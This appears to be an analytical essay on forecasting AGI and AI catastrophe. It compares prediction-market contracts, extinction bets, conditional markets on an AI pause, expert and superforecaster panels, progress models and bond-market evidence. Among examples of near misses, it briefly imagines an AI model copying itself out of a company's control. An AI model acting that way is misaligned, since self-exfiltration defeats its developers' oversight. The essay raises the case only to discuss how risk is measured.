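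The prices of contracts much longer than these may be useless. If a contract on AGI within ten years paid no interest and money elsewhere earned 5% a year, even someone certain that AGI would arrive in time should pay no more than 61 cents for YES. At a price of 50 cents, only people who put the chance above 81% or below 19% would have reason to trade. The market could then stay near 50% for years while most informed people came to believe the chance was 75%.

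## Can a contract capture AGI, an AI catastrophe or the effect of a policy?

Even if locked-up money doesn't bias a contract's price, the price is useful to a planner only if the contract pays out on the event the planner cares about. People can't agree on what counts as AGI, and nobody could collect on a bet that humans will go extinct. In markets that compare the future with and without a policy, even accurate prices can make a good policy look harmful.

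### Four forecasts from one week

In early February 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus was that AGI would arrive in mid-2030, while Manifold traders gave it a 47% chance of arriving before 2028. Traders put the chance that OpenAI would announce AGI by the end of 2025 at 27% on Polymarket and 24% on Kalshi.

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) has the most detailed conditions. An AI must pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it apart from a person. It must score at least 75% in every subject of MMLU, a broad academic exam, and 90% on average. It must also solve 90% of the programming problems in the APPS set on the first attempt and have robotic skills.

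These conditions are fairly easy to check, but an AI could meet them much earlier or later than AGI arrives in any useful sense. An AI that could do every office job would still fail if it couldn't handle physical objects. Because the tasks are all short, an AI could also pass every test and be useless on a month-long project. Somebody also has to run the tests, and in early 2025 nobody had tested most of the leading models on either MMLU or APPS.

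Manifold's definition in *Will we get AGI before 2028?* is much looser and doesn't mention robots. The market resolves YES if someone creates and publicly announces a system that can "theoretically perform any intellectual task that a human being can". The description includes learning quickly and from experience.

To resolve YES, Polymarket's contract required only that OpenAI or an official representative announce that the company had created AGI, according to the rules in Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2025*.

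Manifold gave a 14% chance that some developer would reach AGI in 2025, while Polymarket gave a 27% chance that OpenAI would announce it had done so. If both were right, there was at least a 13% chance that OpenAI would announce an "AGI" that didn't meet Manifold's definition. That was plausible, because an announcement would be good publicity. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to care about the word, since its agreement with Microsoft reportedly cut off Microsoft's access to its technology once it reached AGI, which the two companies had defined as a system able to generate $100 billion in profits.

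Journalists often quote such numbers together. In late 2025, an article in The Information headlined "When Will We Reach AGI" reported that Kalshi and Polymarket gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing AGI the next year, and that Manifold's traders thought AGI was equally likely to come before or after 2036. The first forecast is about a company's statement and the second is about what AI can do, so they are not two points on one timeline. Kalshi's title adds to the confusion, since Solflare lists its announcement contract as "When will OpenAI achieve AGI?"

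### How the forecasts have changed

OpenAI made no such announcement in 2025, so YES lost on both exchanges. The contract had drawn $358,000 on Polymarket, where YES last traded at a tenth of a cent. A single outcome is weak evidence of whether 27% was too high. The other questions are still open.

| Question | February 2025 | Latest forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: first general AI system | median mid-2030 | median November 2030 (October 2026) |
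| Manifold: AGI before 2028 | 47% | 15% (May 2026) |
| Manifold: AGI before 2029 | 57% | 29% (April 2026) |
| Polymarket: OpenAI announces AGI in 2025 | 27% | NO |
| Kalshi: OpenAI announces AGI in 2025 | 24% | NO |

The Metaculus median moved more than the table shows. By October 2025 it had shifted later, to June 2033, and over the following year it shifted earlier by more than two and a half years.

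People changed how the Manifold market would resolve, so its fall from 47% to 15% may not be entirely a loss of confidence in short timelines. The user who wrote the question deleted their account. In spring 2025, traders on a sister market, Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, were arguing about what should replace the creator's judgment. The user leading the discussion suggested copying another market that used a demanding Turing test. Others objected that large labs try to stop their models from deceiving people, so a test of deception would detect AGI a year or two late. Some preferred a "drop-in remote worker" standard, under which an AI counts if it can do everything a remote employee does on a computer. One trader thought even that was too weak, because an AI might do the work without learning quickly from experience. Another asked whether an AI that only kept extensive notes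 would count as learning.

The user leading the discussion admitted to betting heavily on NO. A trader suggested that moderators with no money in these markets should decide instead.

In November 2025 a moderator tied the markets to another Manifold question about the year of AGI. If that question resolves NO for every year up to the deadline, these markets resolve NO too. If it resolves YES, the moderators still have to examine the details. YES therefore requires one more ruling than NO, which should lower the price even if nobody changes their mind about AI.

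Traders disagreed about why prices had fallen. In the comments on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2027?*, which stood at 3% in May 2026, one trader blamed fading excitement about OpenAI's o3 model, then noticed that the price had dropped before o3 came out. Another thought people had realised that moderators would be more conservative than the market's creator. We can't tell from the price history how much each explanation contributed, so the drop from 47% to 15% is poor evidence that informed people now expect AGI later.

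### Has OpenAI announced AGI?

Contracts on whether OpenAI will announce AGI seem to avoid the need to define it, but they can be hard to resolve because the company's leaders have made ambiguous statements. Sam Altman told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it" and a few days later called this "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", according to Techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*.

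OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, came closer on 3 September 2026, when the company released GPT-6 Astra. He personally believes that OpenAI has reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualifies, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) makes his position sound more definite.

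Under Polymarket's 2025 contract, a president is surely an official representative of the company, but a personal belief isn't obviously an announcement on its behalf. Kalshi's rule doesn't settle the point either. Two honest judges could rule differently on Brockman's remarks, although Astra's capabilities would be the same either way. Kalshi's April prices, including the 44% for an announcement before 2030, predate those remarks, so they may have changed a lot since then without any change in views about the technology.

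### Would a better definition help?

Other question writers have tried to define AGI more precisely. Manifold's *By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* uses a score that averages ten equally weighted cognitive abilities. A model must score above 95% to count; GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 58%. This gives traders a number to follow. But the definition's creators, or someone using comparable methods, must publish the score within six months of the model's release, so a model good enough to pass wouldn't count if nobody scored it in time.

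Manifold's *In what year will we have AGI?* uses the remote-worker standard. Its creator decides the outcome and also bets on it, but has promised to explain the decision and let someone else decide if necessary. Manifold's *What will be the first year that a poll majority says* uses a yearly poll on whether AGI existed in the year before, with no definition of AGI. The poll measures how people use the word, which could change faster than the technology.

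A strict definition of AGI can also set the wrong conditions. Traders on Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance that the AI that eventually meets Metaculus's conditions won't deserve to be called AGI. The worry is reasonable, but the number itself means little, because only seven people had traded and the question's creator will decide the outcome by personal judgment.

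Two Metaculus questions with many of the same users give the clearest evidence of how much wording matters. In October 2026, the median date for the first "weakly general" AI was September 2027, more than three years before the median for the first "general" AI. On a third question, the crowd expected superintelligence about 28 months after weak AGI, which would be January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. A planner who took all three forecasts at face value would expect superintelligence to arrive before general intelligence. Medians from different groups don't have to add up, and the third question has a very wide range, from 8 to 117 months. But the most likely explanation is that "general" on Metaculus includes robotics and particular tests that a superintelligent system might not have passed yet.

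A question about one consequence of AI is usually more useful for planning than a question about AGI. Someone deciding whether to train new safety researchers could ask when AI will do a specified share of safety research, and a labour ministry could ask about employment in a named occupation.

### What is a dollar worth after AGI?

Even with a perfect definition of AGI, the market price could be far from what traders believe, because the payout would come in a world that AGI may have transformed. A commenter on Manifold's market for AGI before 2027 argued that NO was the only reasonable bet, because if AGI arrived, "we're all done for anyways" and Manifold's points would be useless.

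The size of this effect depends on m, the value of a dollar after AGI compared with a dollar if AGI doesn't arrive. Take a trader who believes AGI has a chance p of arriving before the deadline and can buy YES at a price P. If AGI arrives, the trader gains 1 − P dollars, each worth m. If it doesn't, the trader loses P ordinary dollars. A risk-neutral trader, who cares only about the average result, has no reason to buy or sell when

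p × m × (1 − P) = (1 − p) × P

and solving for the price gives

P = pm ÷ (pm + 1 − p)

| Trader's belief in AGI | Price if m = 0.2 | Price if m = 0.5 | Price if m = 1 | Price if m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 11% | 20% | 33% |
| 50% | 17% | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| 80% | 44% | 67% | 80% | 89% |

A low price on an AGI contract can mean that traders doubt AGI is coming, or that they are sure it's coming and expect their money to be useless afterwards. A funder would need to respond very differently to those two beliefs. A price of 44% fits traders who think AGI is 80% likely if they expect a dollar to be worth a fifth as much to them with AGI as without it. It also fits traders who think AGI is only 28% likely if they expect a dollar to be worth twice as much with AGI.

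Nobody knows m. It would be below 1 if AGI made everyone so rich that an extra dollar hardly mattered, or if courts and banks stopped working. It would be above 1 for a programmer who expected AGI to take their job, because the payout would arrive when they needed it. Such a person might buy YES as insurance even at a price above their own estimate of the probability. Metaculus users expect both strong growth and job losses. They forecast that five years after AGI, the world economy will be growing at 7.4% a year and only about 40% of Americans will have jobs, compared with roughly 60% in recent years. Only a few dozen people answered each question.

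Because m differs from person to person, people can trade without disagreeing about AI. Suppose a retired millionaire and a young programmer both think AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by the contract's deadline. If m is 0.2 for the millionaire and 2 for the programmer, a YES share is worth 17 cents to the millionaire and 67 cents to the programmer. The millionaire could sell the programmer a share at 40 cents, and both would expect to benefit. A website would then report a 40% chance of AGI, even though both traders think the chance is 50%.

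The distortion should be small for some contracts. If OpenAI announces AGI as a marketing exercise, money will be worth the same the next day, and m for Kalshi's contract is close to 1. The better a contract captures a real transformation of the economy, the more its price depends on m. (Interest rates, another market price that people use as evidence on AGI, have a related problem, which the next section covers.)

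### Betting on extinction

A contract on human extinction has a fair price of zero, however likely people think extinction is, because nobody would be left to spend the payout. Even a trader who is 90% sure that AI will kill everyone has nothing to gain from buying a share. Any price above zero must come from the cost of locking up money, from people trading to make a point, or from people who aren't thinking about the payout.

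*Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses*, by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, argues that markets can't discipline people who underestimate the risk of catastrophe, because they lose nothing until a disaster happens, while people who overestimate it lose a little money every year. Armstrong considers the difficulty of collecting winnings after a catastrophe a lesser problem, since many disasters would leave survivors or unfold slowly. Robin Hanson has suggested trading tickets to a refuge, since these would be worth something to a buyer who expected to survive.

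Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year. The chance of getting through 20 years without one is 0.99²⁰, or 82%. A trader who wrongly believed the risk was zero and bet against a catastrophe every year would therefore probably win every bet, and end up with more money and more influence over the price. Hayek's argument for markets depends on mistaken traders losing money, which usually wouldn't happen here.

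### Paying the pessimist first

A bet on the end of the world can work if the optimist pays in advance, since the pessimist couldn't collect afterwards. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Eliezer Yudkowsky $100. If AI that nobody controls hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the Earth's surface.

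Doubling money in 13 years requires a return of 5.5% a year, so Caplan regarded the deal as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below that. In the comments on Caplan's post, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the deal differed from any other loan, since nobody would repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. This objection is serious because someone who can borrow at 3% after inflation should borrow from a bank rather than from Caplan, however certain they are that the world will end.

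Yudkowsky's beliefs are also harder to infer from the bet than its terms suggest. Someone who valued money in 2017 and 2030 equally would have to put the chance of doom at 50% or more to accept it. The threshold falls to 35% for someone who discounted future money by 2% a year, and to 17% at 4% a year. Yudkowsky wrote that the bet didn't necessarily reflect a strong view. He had recently lost two large bets while Caplan kept winning, and he joked that he wanted Caplan's luck on the side of human survival.

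Years earlier, Yudkowsky had proposed a market along these lines. Someone who expected gold to become worthless in 2020 would receive an ounce a year for the ten years before that, then pay back two ounces a year for the ten years after. Hanson pointed out that prices would mostly reflect interest rates, because anyone who wanted money sooner would make the same trade, and Yudkowsky conceded this.

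Greg Colbourn, an investor who thinks AI is likely to kill everyone soon, made a bigger bet of this kind in 2024. A donor to animal-welfare charities sent €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe €20,000 plus inflation. Colbourn put the chance of never having to pay at about 50%, so by his own estimate he would break even on average. The donor put the risk of extinction at about one in ten million a year.

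The terms work out at about 21% interest a year after inflation. A commenter pointed out that Colbourn could have donated the same amount with an ordinary loan and repaid much less. Colbourn replied that banks wouldn't lend to him because his income was irregular, though he could get loans backed by cryptocurrency at about 10%. He also said he made the bet mainly to show publicly that he meant what he said. Others complained that betting for that reason makes bets a worse guide to what people believe.

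Paying first also requires trust, because a pessimist who expects the world to end may spend everything and be unable to repay. The optimist can demand collateral, but a pessimist who sets aside €20,000 to receive €10,000 has less to spend than before, which defeats the purpose. Colbourn looked into offering his house as security and heard that such a contract probably wouldn't be enforceable. The donor calculated that the bet would beat an investment in shares if Colbourn repaid at least 60% of what he owed, and relied on Colbourn's reputation.

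These bets are useful for showing that two people really disagree, but they can't produce a market probability because each deal depends on the parties' need for cash, trust in each other and wish for attention.

### Near misses and unpaid forecasts

Armstrong suggests markets on near misses instead, because people survive them and they happen often enough for traders to learn from the results. Armstrong's examples are a large meteor passing between the Earth and the Moon, conventional wars involving nuclear powers, and the rates of nuclear and biotech accidents. Traders who underestimate these risks regularly lose money, as do those who overestimate them. For AI, comparable events might include a model copying itself out of a company's control or an automated attack that shuts down a hospital system.

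Turning a near-miss price into a probability of catastrophe requires an estimate of how often near misses become catastrophes. If traders expect four serious AI incidents a year and one in a thousand would grow into a catastrophe, the annual risk is about 0.4%, but if one in a hundred would, it's about 4%. The market estimates only the number of incidents, and people worried about AI disagree most about the fraction that would become catastrophes. Near misses can also frighten companies into being more careful, so a year with many of them might be followed by safer ones.

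The simplest remedy is to ask people for a probability and pay them nothing. On Metaculus, 168 forecasters give a 1% chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI. They can answer that question without considering what money would be worth after a catastrophe. But if humans go extinct, nobody will be left to receive a bad score, so a forecaster who cared only about points would enter the lowest number the site allows. The 1% is an opinion poll of people who like forecasting, and no future event can show that it was too low. Colbourn has put the chance of doom after AGI at about 90%. A planner choosing between these numbers has to examine the arguments behind them, because neither a market nor a scoring rule can show which is right.

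### What a conditional market measures

Governments also want to know whether a policy would make AI safer. Hanson's conditional markets, which price an outcome with and without a policy, seem designed for this. Suppose a trader pays 16 cents for a share in the market on whether a catastrophe would follow a pause in AI development. If the pause never happens, the exchange cancels the trade and returns the 16 cents, so the trader can gain or lose money only if there is a pause.

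The trouble is that governments don't adopt pauses at random. Suppose AI is equally likely to be highly dangerous or not very dangerous. Traders don't know which, but the government will learn more before it decides, and it's more likely to adopt a pause if the danger is high.

| | High danger | Low danger |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the government adopts a pause | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of catastrophe with a pause | 20% | 1% |
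| Chance of catastrophe without a pause | 30% | 2% |

A pause helps in both cases. In a hypothetical set of 100 such worlds, half dangerous and half safer, governments adopt a pause in 40 of the dangerous worlds and 10 of the safer ones. On average, catastrophes follow in 8 of those 40 and 0.1 of those 10, which is 8.1 of the 50 worlds with a pause, or 16%. The 50 worlds without a pause are 10 dangerous ones, with an average of 3 catastrophes, and 40 safer ones, with 0.8, which is 3.8 of the 50, or 8%.

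So well-informed traders would set the price at 16% with a pause and 8% without, even if nobody made a mistake or manipulated the market. The pause looks as if it doubles the risk because a pause is more likely when the risk is already high. Similarly, people in hospital die more often than people at home because they were sicker to begin with.

A government needs to compare pausing in all 100 worlds with pausing in none. Always pausing would lead to 10 catastrophes in the dangerous worlds and 0.5 in the safer ones, a risk of 10.5%. Never pausing would lead to 15 and 1, a risk of 16%, so pausing cuts the risk by about a third. A legislature that trusted the market and ruled out a pause would raise the risk from 11.9%, the average under its existing habits, to 16%.

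The bias can also make a policy look more effective than it is. If careful governments are the ones that pass licensing laws, places with such laws will have fewer accidents even if the laws do nothing.

### Can better design fix this?

The misleading gap appears because the government's choice reveals information that prices don't yet reflect. The problem would disappear if the level of danger became public before trading closed. If everybody knew the world was dangerous, the prices would be 20% with a pause and 30% without, and the difference between them would be the pause's true benefit. Exchanges could therefore keep these markets open until just before the vote, and governments could publish their evidence before trading closes. But officials deciding on a pause would probably have confidential briefings from AI companies and intelligence agencies that traders can't see.

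Another option is to split the market by some public measure of danger, such as the results of a standard safety test. Traders would price the chance of a catastrophe with and without a pause, first assuming good results and then assuming bad ones. That takes four contracts instead of two, and it is often hard to attract $10,000 to even one. The split also works only if the measure captures everything that influences both the decision to pause and the risk of catastrophe.

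Random assignment addresses the problem of hidden information. A government could promise that there is a 5% chance it will use a lottery to decide whether to pause, and that bets will count only if it uses the lottery. A pause by lottery is equally likely in a safe world and a dangerous one, so the prices would be 10.5% and 16%, which is the correct comparison.

The drawback is that most bets would never count. If the lottery decides 5% of the time and picks a pause in half of those cases, a contract on what happens after a pause counts 2.5% of the time. A trader who would otherwise expect to make $10 on a $100 position can then expect to make 25 cents, too little to pay for much research into AI risk. Traders must also believe that the government would obey the lottery, and it's hard to imagine a legislature deciding at random whether to halt a major industry.

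Smaller, repeated decisions suit this method far better. A funder could choose by lottery among grant applications that reviewers rate equally, and a regulator could randomly pick which AI companies get a surprise inspection. Markets on the results would estimate the effect of the grant or inspection, and the funder could check the market prices against what happened. These estimates wouldn't necessarily apply to a national policy, since an inspection at one company may change how its rivals behave.

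Under Hanson's futarchy, the government would commit itself to whichever policy the market favoured, so secret briefings would have no influence on the choice. But traders would have to allow for what other traders know. If the market will favour a pause only when a trader has alarming evidence, a pause is still a sign of danger, and the original bias partly returns. Companies would also have a much stronger reason to manipulate the price if it determined the law.

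All these designs also share the payout problem. If the catastrophe would leave money worthless, the prices with and without a pause will both be close to zero. Traders could instead bet on an outcome people would survive, such as the number of serious AI incidents reported each year. But a safety law might well require companies to report incidents they used to keep quiet about, and traders would then correctly forecast that passing the law would increase the number reported.

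## How do market prices compare with other AI forecasts?

Planners who distrust a market price can turn to surveys, expert panels, models of AI progress, bond and share prices and, since 2026, AI systems that forecast about as well as skilled people. Markets and crowds have a good record in general. *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports a study of about a million questions on Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, which found that events happened about as often as forecast, though there were consistent errors on some important subjects. On AI, nearly every source has made large errors, and most expected too little progress.

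### A one-year survey

Around the end of 2024, the online publication AI Digest asked people to forecast AI progress during 2025. The 421 respondents were an unusual group. According to Epoch AI, which analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, 73% claimed some experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines that beat human workers at every task by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance of such machines leading to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

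| Question | Starting figure | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research (human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing faults in software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
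| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on two benchmarks and 7 to 20 points off on the other three. The 7-point miss on SWE-bench was large relative to the actual gain, since forecasters expected the score to rise 16 points from 71.7% and it rose 9.

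The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because the survey's starting figure was out of date. OpenAI and Anthropic together were already earning about $6.4 billion a year by the end of 2024. Many respondents also expected revenue to only double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. Tripling $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

Respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three, so the median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Three questions are far too few to judge skill, but they were the closest in the survey to what a safety funder wants to know.

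People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate at forecasting benchmark scores a year ahead than people who expected such machines later. An accurate one-year forecast is therefore weak evidence that someone's AI timeline is right. Two people can agree about next year's scores and still disagree about how much those scores matter.

### A standing panel of experts and superforecasters

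The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has over 330 computer scientists, economists, industry experts and policy specialists, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. It also has 60 superforecasters, who earned the title in earlier tournaments on geopolitics. The institute asks members of the public many of the same questions.

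The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of AGI collected in April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a strong professional (one at the 90th percentile) on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the survey's panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

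The 2050 figure leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Half of 80% is 40%, so these answers imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The experts also put a 75% chance on 2065 or earlier if AGI arrives at all, so the overall 50% point is roughly 2057, though medians from many people don't combine exactly. The median among Metaculus users was 2033 in February 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, and November 2030 by October. Metaculus's definition of AGI includes robotic skills and LEAP's doesn't, so the definitions alone are unlikely to explain a gap of more than two decades.

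For the LEAP question, panellists predict what the panel will later think, which further complicates the comparison. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to revise an earlier report because it had misdescribed a question framed this way.

One of the same survey's year-end forecasts almost came true while people were still answering. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a software task can be, in hours of a human expert's time, before an AI's success rate drops below 80%. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, so more than four-fifths of the rise that experts expected by December had already happened.

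Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, later compared many such forecasts with events. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts did better but still underestimated it. He found that the leaders of AI companies were somewhat too optimistic, as developments they predicted would take six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

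Todd's own forecasts were higher than most but still too low. In 2025, Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it had reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd forecast 23% by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% a year early. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July.

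Scoring these forecasts in October may exaggerate how much the panel underestimated AI progress, because a forecast can be proved too low before its deadline but not too high. If someone forecast a score of 60% by December, a score of 70% in September already shows that the forecast was too low. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue may turn out to be too high. Most forecasters, including Todd, were also right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. But the forecasts on mathematics and coding missed by so much, and so early, that the remaining questions can't change the conclusion about those subjects.

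Superforecasters no longer always predict slower AI progress than experts do. In spring 2026 they expected AI to handle eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. Over nine months, they had also raised their estimate of how important AI will be by 2040 about twice as much as the experts had. A planner who adjusts current superforecasts upwards because of errors made in 2025 might overcorrect, since the superforecasters may already have partly corrected those errors.

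LEAP can ask questions that no exchange would list. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. A market on that question would tie up traders' money for 24 years.

### What AI researchers expected

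In a December 2024 survey, over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences were asked when AI would solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium problems. Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution in September 2026, 21 months after the survey, so the median forecast was about 28 years too late.

An earlier survey in the same series, which asked 352 AI scientists about 32 milestones, was judged much more favorably. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at it six years later and found that the scientists had been about right overall. The two results are compatible because people can predict steady progress well and still miss an acceleration, and a score averaged over 32 milestones can hide one very large error. But the later failure shows that building AI systems for a living doesn't make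 someone good at predicting when those systems will reach a distant goal.

### Models of AI progress

The AI Futures Project, which published the AI 2027 scenario in 2025, calculates a date from stated assumptions. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their forecasts sharply earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026). All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. Before the update, even the most bullish of them had given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

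Their biggest reason was a METR estimate that Anthropic is now making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer from this that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

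They then used several methods to find a new date:

- Extending the recent rate of improvement in AI's research judgment in a straight line gives July to September 2027.
- Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated gives late 2027.
- Extending reports of how much AI increases researchers' output gives mid-2028.
- Keeping only the runs of their older model that match the 1.7 speed-up gives February 2027.

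Several of the methods depend on figures about one company, so the agreement between these dates is less reassuring than it looks. METR also said it would not be surprised if Anthropic's true rate of progress were 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. At 1.3 times, if AI accounted for 80% of the extra progress, it would be speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.2. One run of the project's model already assumes that speed-up for May 2026, so in that case AI's contribution would hardly have grown since spring.

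The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI progress much, whereas a market price includes that possibility. If someone gave a 70% chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 without a slowdown, and a 25% chance of a slowdown that would prevent one, their overall probability, which is the figure to compare with a market price, would be about 53%. The authors want AI companies to pause, and they published quickly because they consider the matter urgent. They warn that the modelling may contain errors but think any errors are very unlikely to overturn the conclusion.

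The project's record is among the better ones so far. Todd reports that AI has moved 70% to 90% as fast as in AI 2027, which described its authors' single most likely path rather than their median forecast. Revenue, however, has grown faster than in the scenario. AI 2027 projected annual revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

### What interest rates and share prices can show

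Bond markets are vastly deeper than any prediction market, so it would be useful if they contained a forecast of AI. The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that they do. People save less if they expect to be much richer soon, because they will hardly need the money, and they also save less if they expect to be dead. When people save less, borrowers must pay more, so real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise in both cases. The standard formula is

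r = ρ + σg

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is how heavily people discount the future (including the chance of dying), g is the expected growth rate, and σ is how much people want to avoid ups and downs in their spending. Some economists write the last term as g/σ, with σ defined the other way round.

With σ at 1 and ρ at 1%, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%. In an essay that preceded the paper, Chow and colleagues calculated that the rate would be 31% if AI raised growth to 30% a year. An extra 10% chance of extinction each year would raise ρ, and therefore the rate, by about 10 percentage points. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded on 31 March 2026, Halperin put the American 30-year real rate at 2.75%. That was the highest in 20 to 25 years but far below what investors would demand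 if they confidently expected explosive growth.

A low rate is much weaker evidence against a moderate chance of transformative AI. Suppose there is a chance q that, well before a 30-year bond pays out, AI either makes everyone so rich that a dollar hardly matters or kills everyone. The bond is then worth about 1 − q times what it would otherwise be worth, which raises its annual yield by only

−ln(1 − q) ÷ 30

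A 10% chance of either outcome adds 0.35 percentage points to the interest rate, a 50% chance adds 2.3 points, and a 90% chance adds 7.7. If the rate would have been 2.75% without AI, investors give no chance to either outcome. If it would have been 1.5%, they give a chance of about 31%. Economists can't determine the rate without AI that precisely, so the bond market is strong evidence against near-certainty but provides little evidence about chances below a third.

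Yudkowsky objects that nobody has a reason to push rates to the right level. Suppose a trader who expects disaster borrows 30-year inflation-linked bonds and sells them at a yield of 2.75%. If the yield then rises to 5%, a bond with a single final payment loses 48% of its value, and the trader can buy the bonds back at a profit decades before they are due. But yields rise only if many other investors change their minds first. They do in a pandemic because everyone can see the disease spreading, but Yudkowsky argues that with AI, most people wouldn't agree that they were about to die until it was too late to collect. If he is right, low rates show only that investors don't expect such agreement within a few years.

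The objection is strong for extinction but weaker for growth, because faster growth would show up in official statistics and investors would be alive to profit from it. Yudkowsky also doubts that anyone can predict how interest rates will react to something strange, and cites their unexpected path during the Covid pandemic.

Newer evidence supports that doubt. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, revised July 2026) examines US government bond yields around 30 major model releases by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if the releases made investors expect faster growth or more danger. The fall was concentrated around releases that moved Metaculus's median date for general AI earlier.

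Bond investors therefore seem to react to AI news, but nobody knows what they are thinking. In the simplest model, the average release lowered expected growth in consumption by about 0.05 points a year, or reduced the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Other models allow yields to fall because investors expect faster growth:

- The gains from AI may go mostly to people who own shares, while the people who buy safe bonds expect to lose out. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a model by Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% and the safe interest rate falls to near zero.
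- Faster growth may make government debt safer, because tax revenue rises much more than spending. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, estimate that an extra 0.1 points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US debt.

According to Andrews and Farboodi, the follow-up study *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that bond yields fell around the release of closed models but rose around the release of models that anyone can download. Because a fall in yields has so many possible explanations, a planner can't convert it into a later or an earlier date for AGI.

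Share prices are even harder to interpret. Extinction would make shares worthless, so we can't tell from a high price how much danger investors see. Faster growth raises future profits, but it should also raise the interest rate at which investors discount them, so share prices could rise or fall. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), which AI agents wrote except for the preface, suggests that investors who fear AI will take their income may buy AI shares as insurance and pay more than they expect the shares to earn.

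### Can AI systems forecast better than people?

In 2024, a study found that the pooled forecasts of several language models rivalled those of a human crowd, but *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025) points out that the study covered only 30 questions. The evidence is now much better. Most of the leading systems combine a language model with software that searches for news, splits a question into smaller ones and averages several answers.

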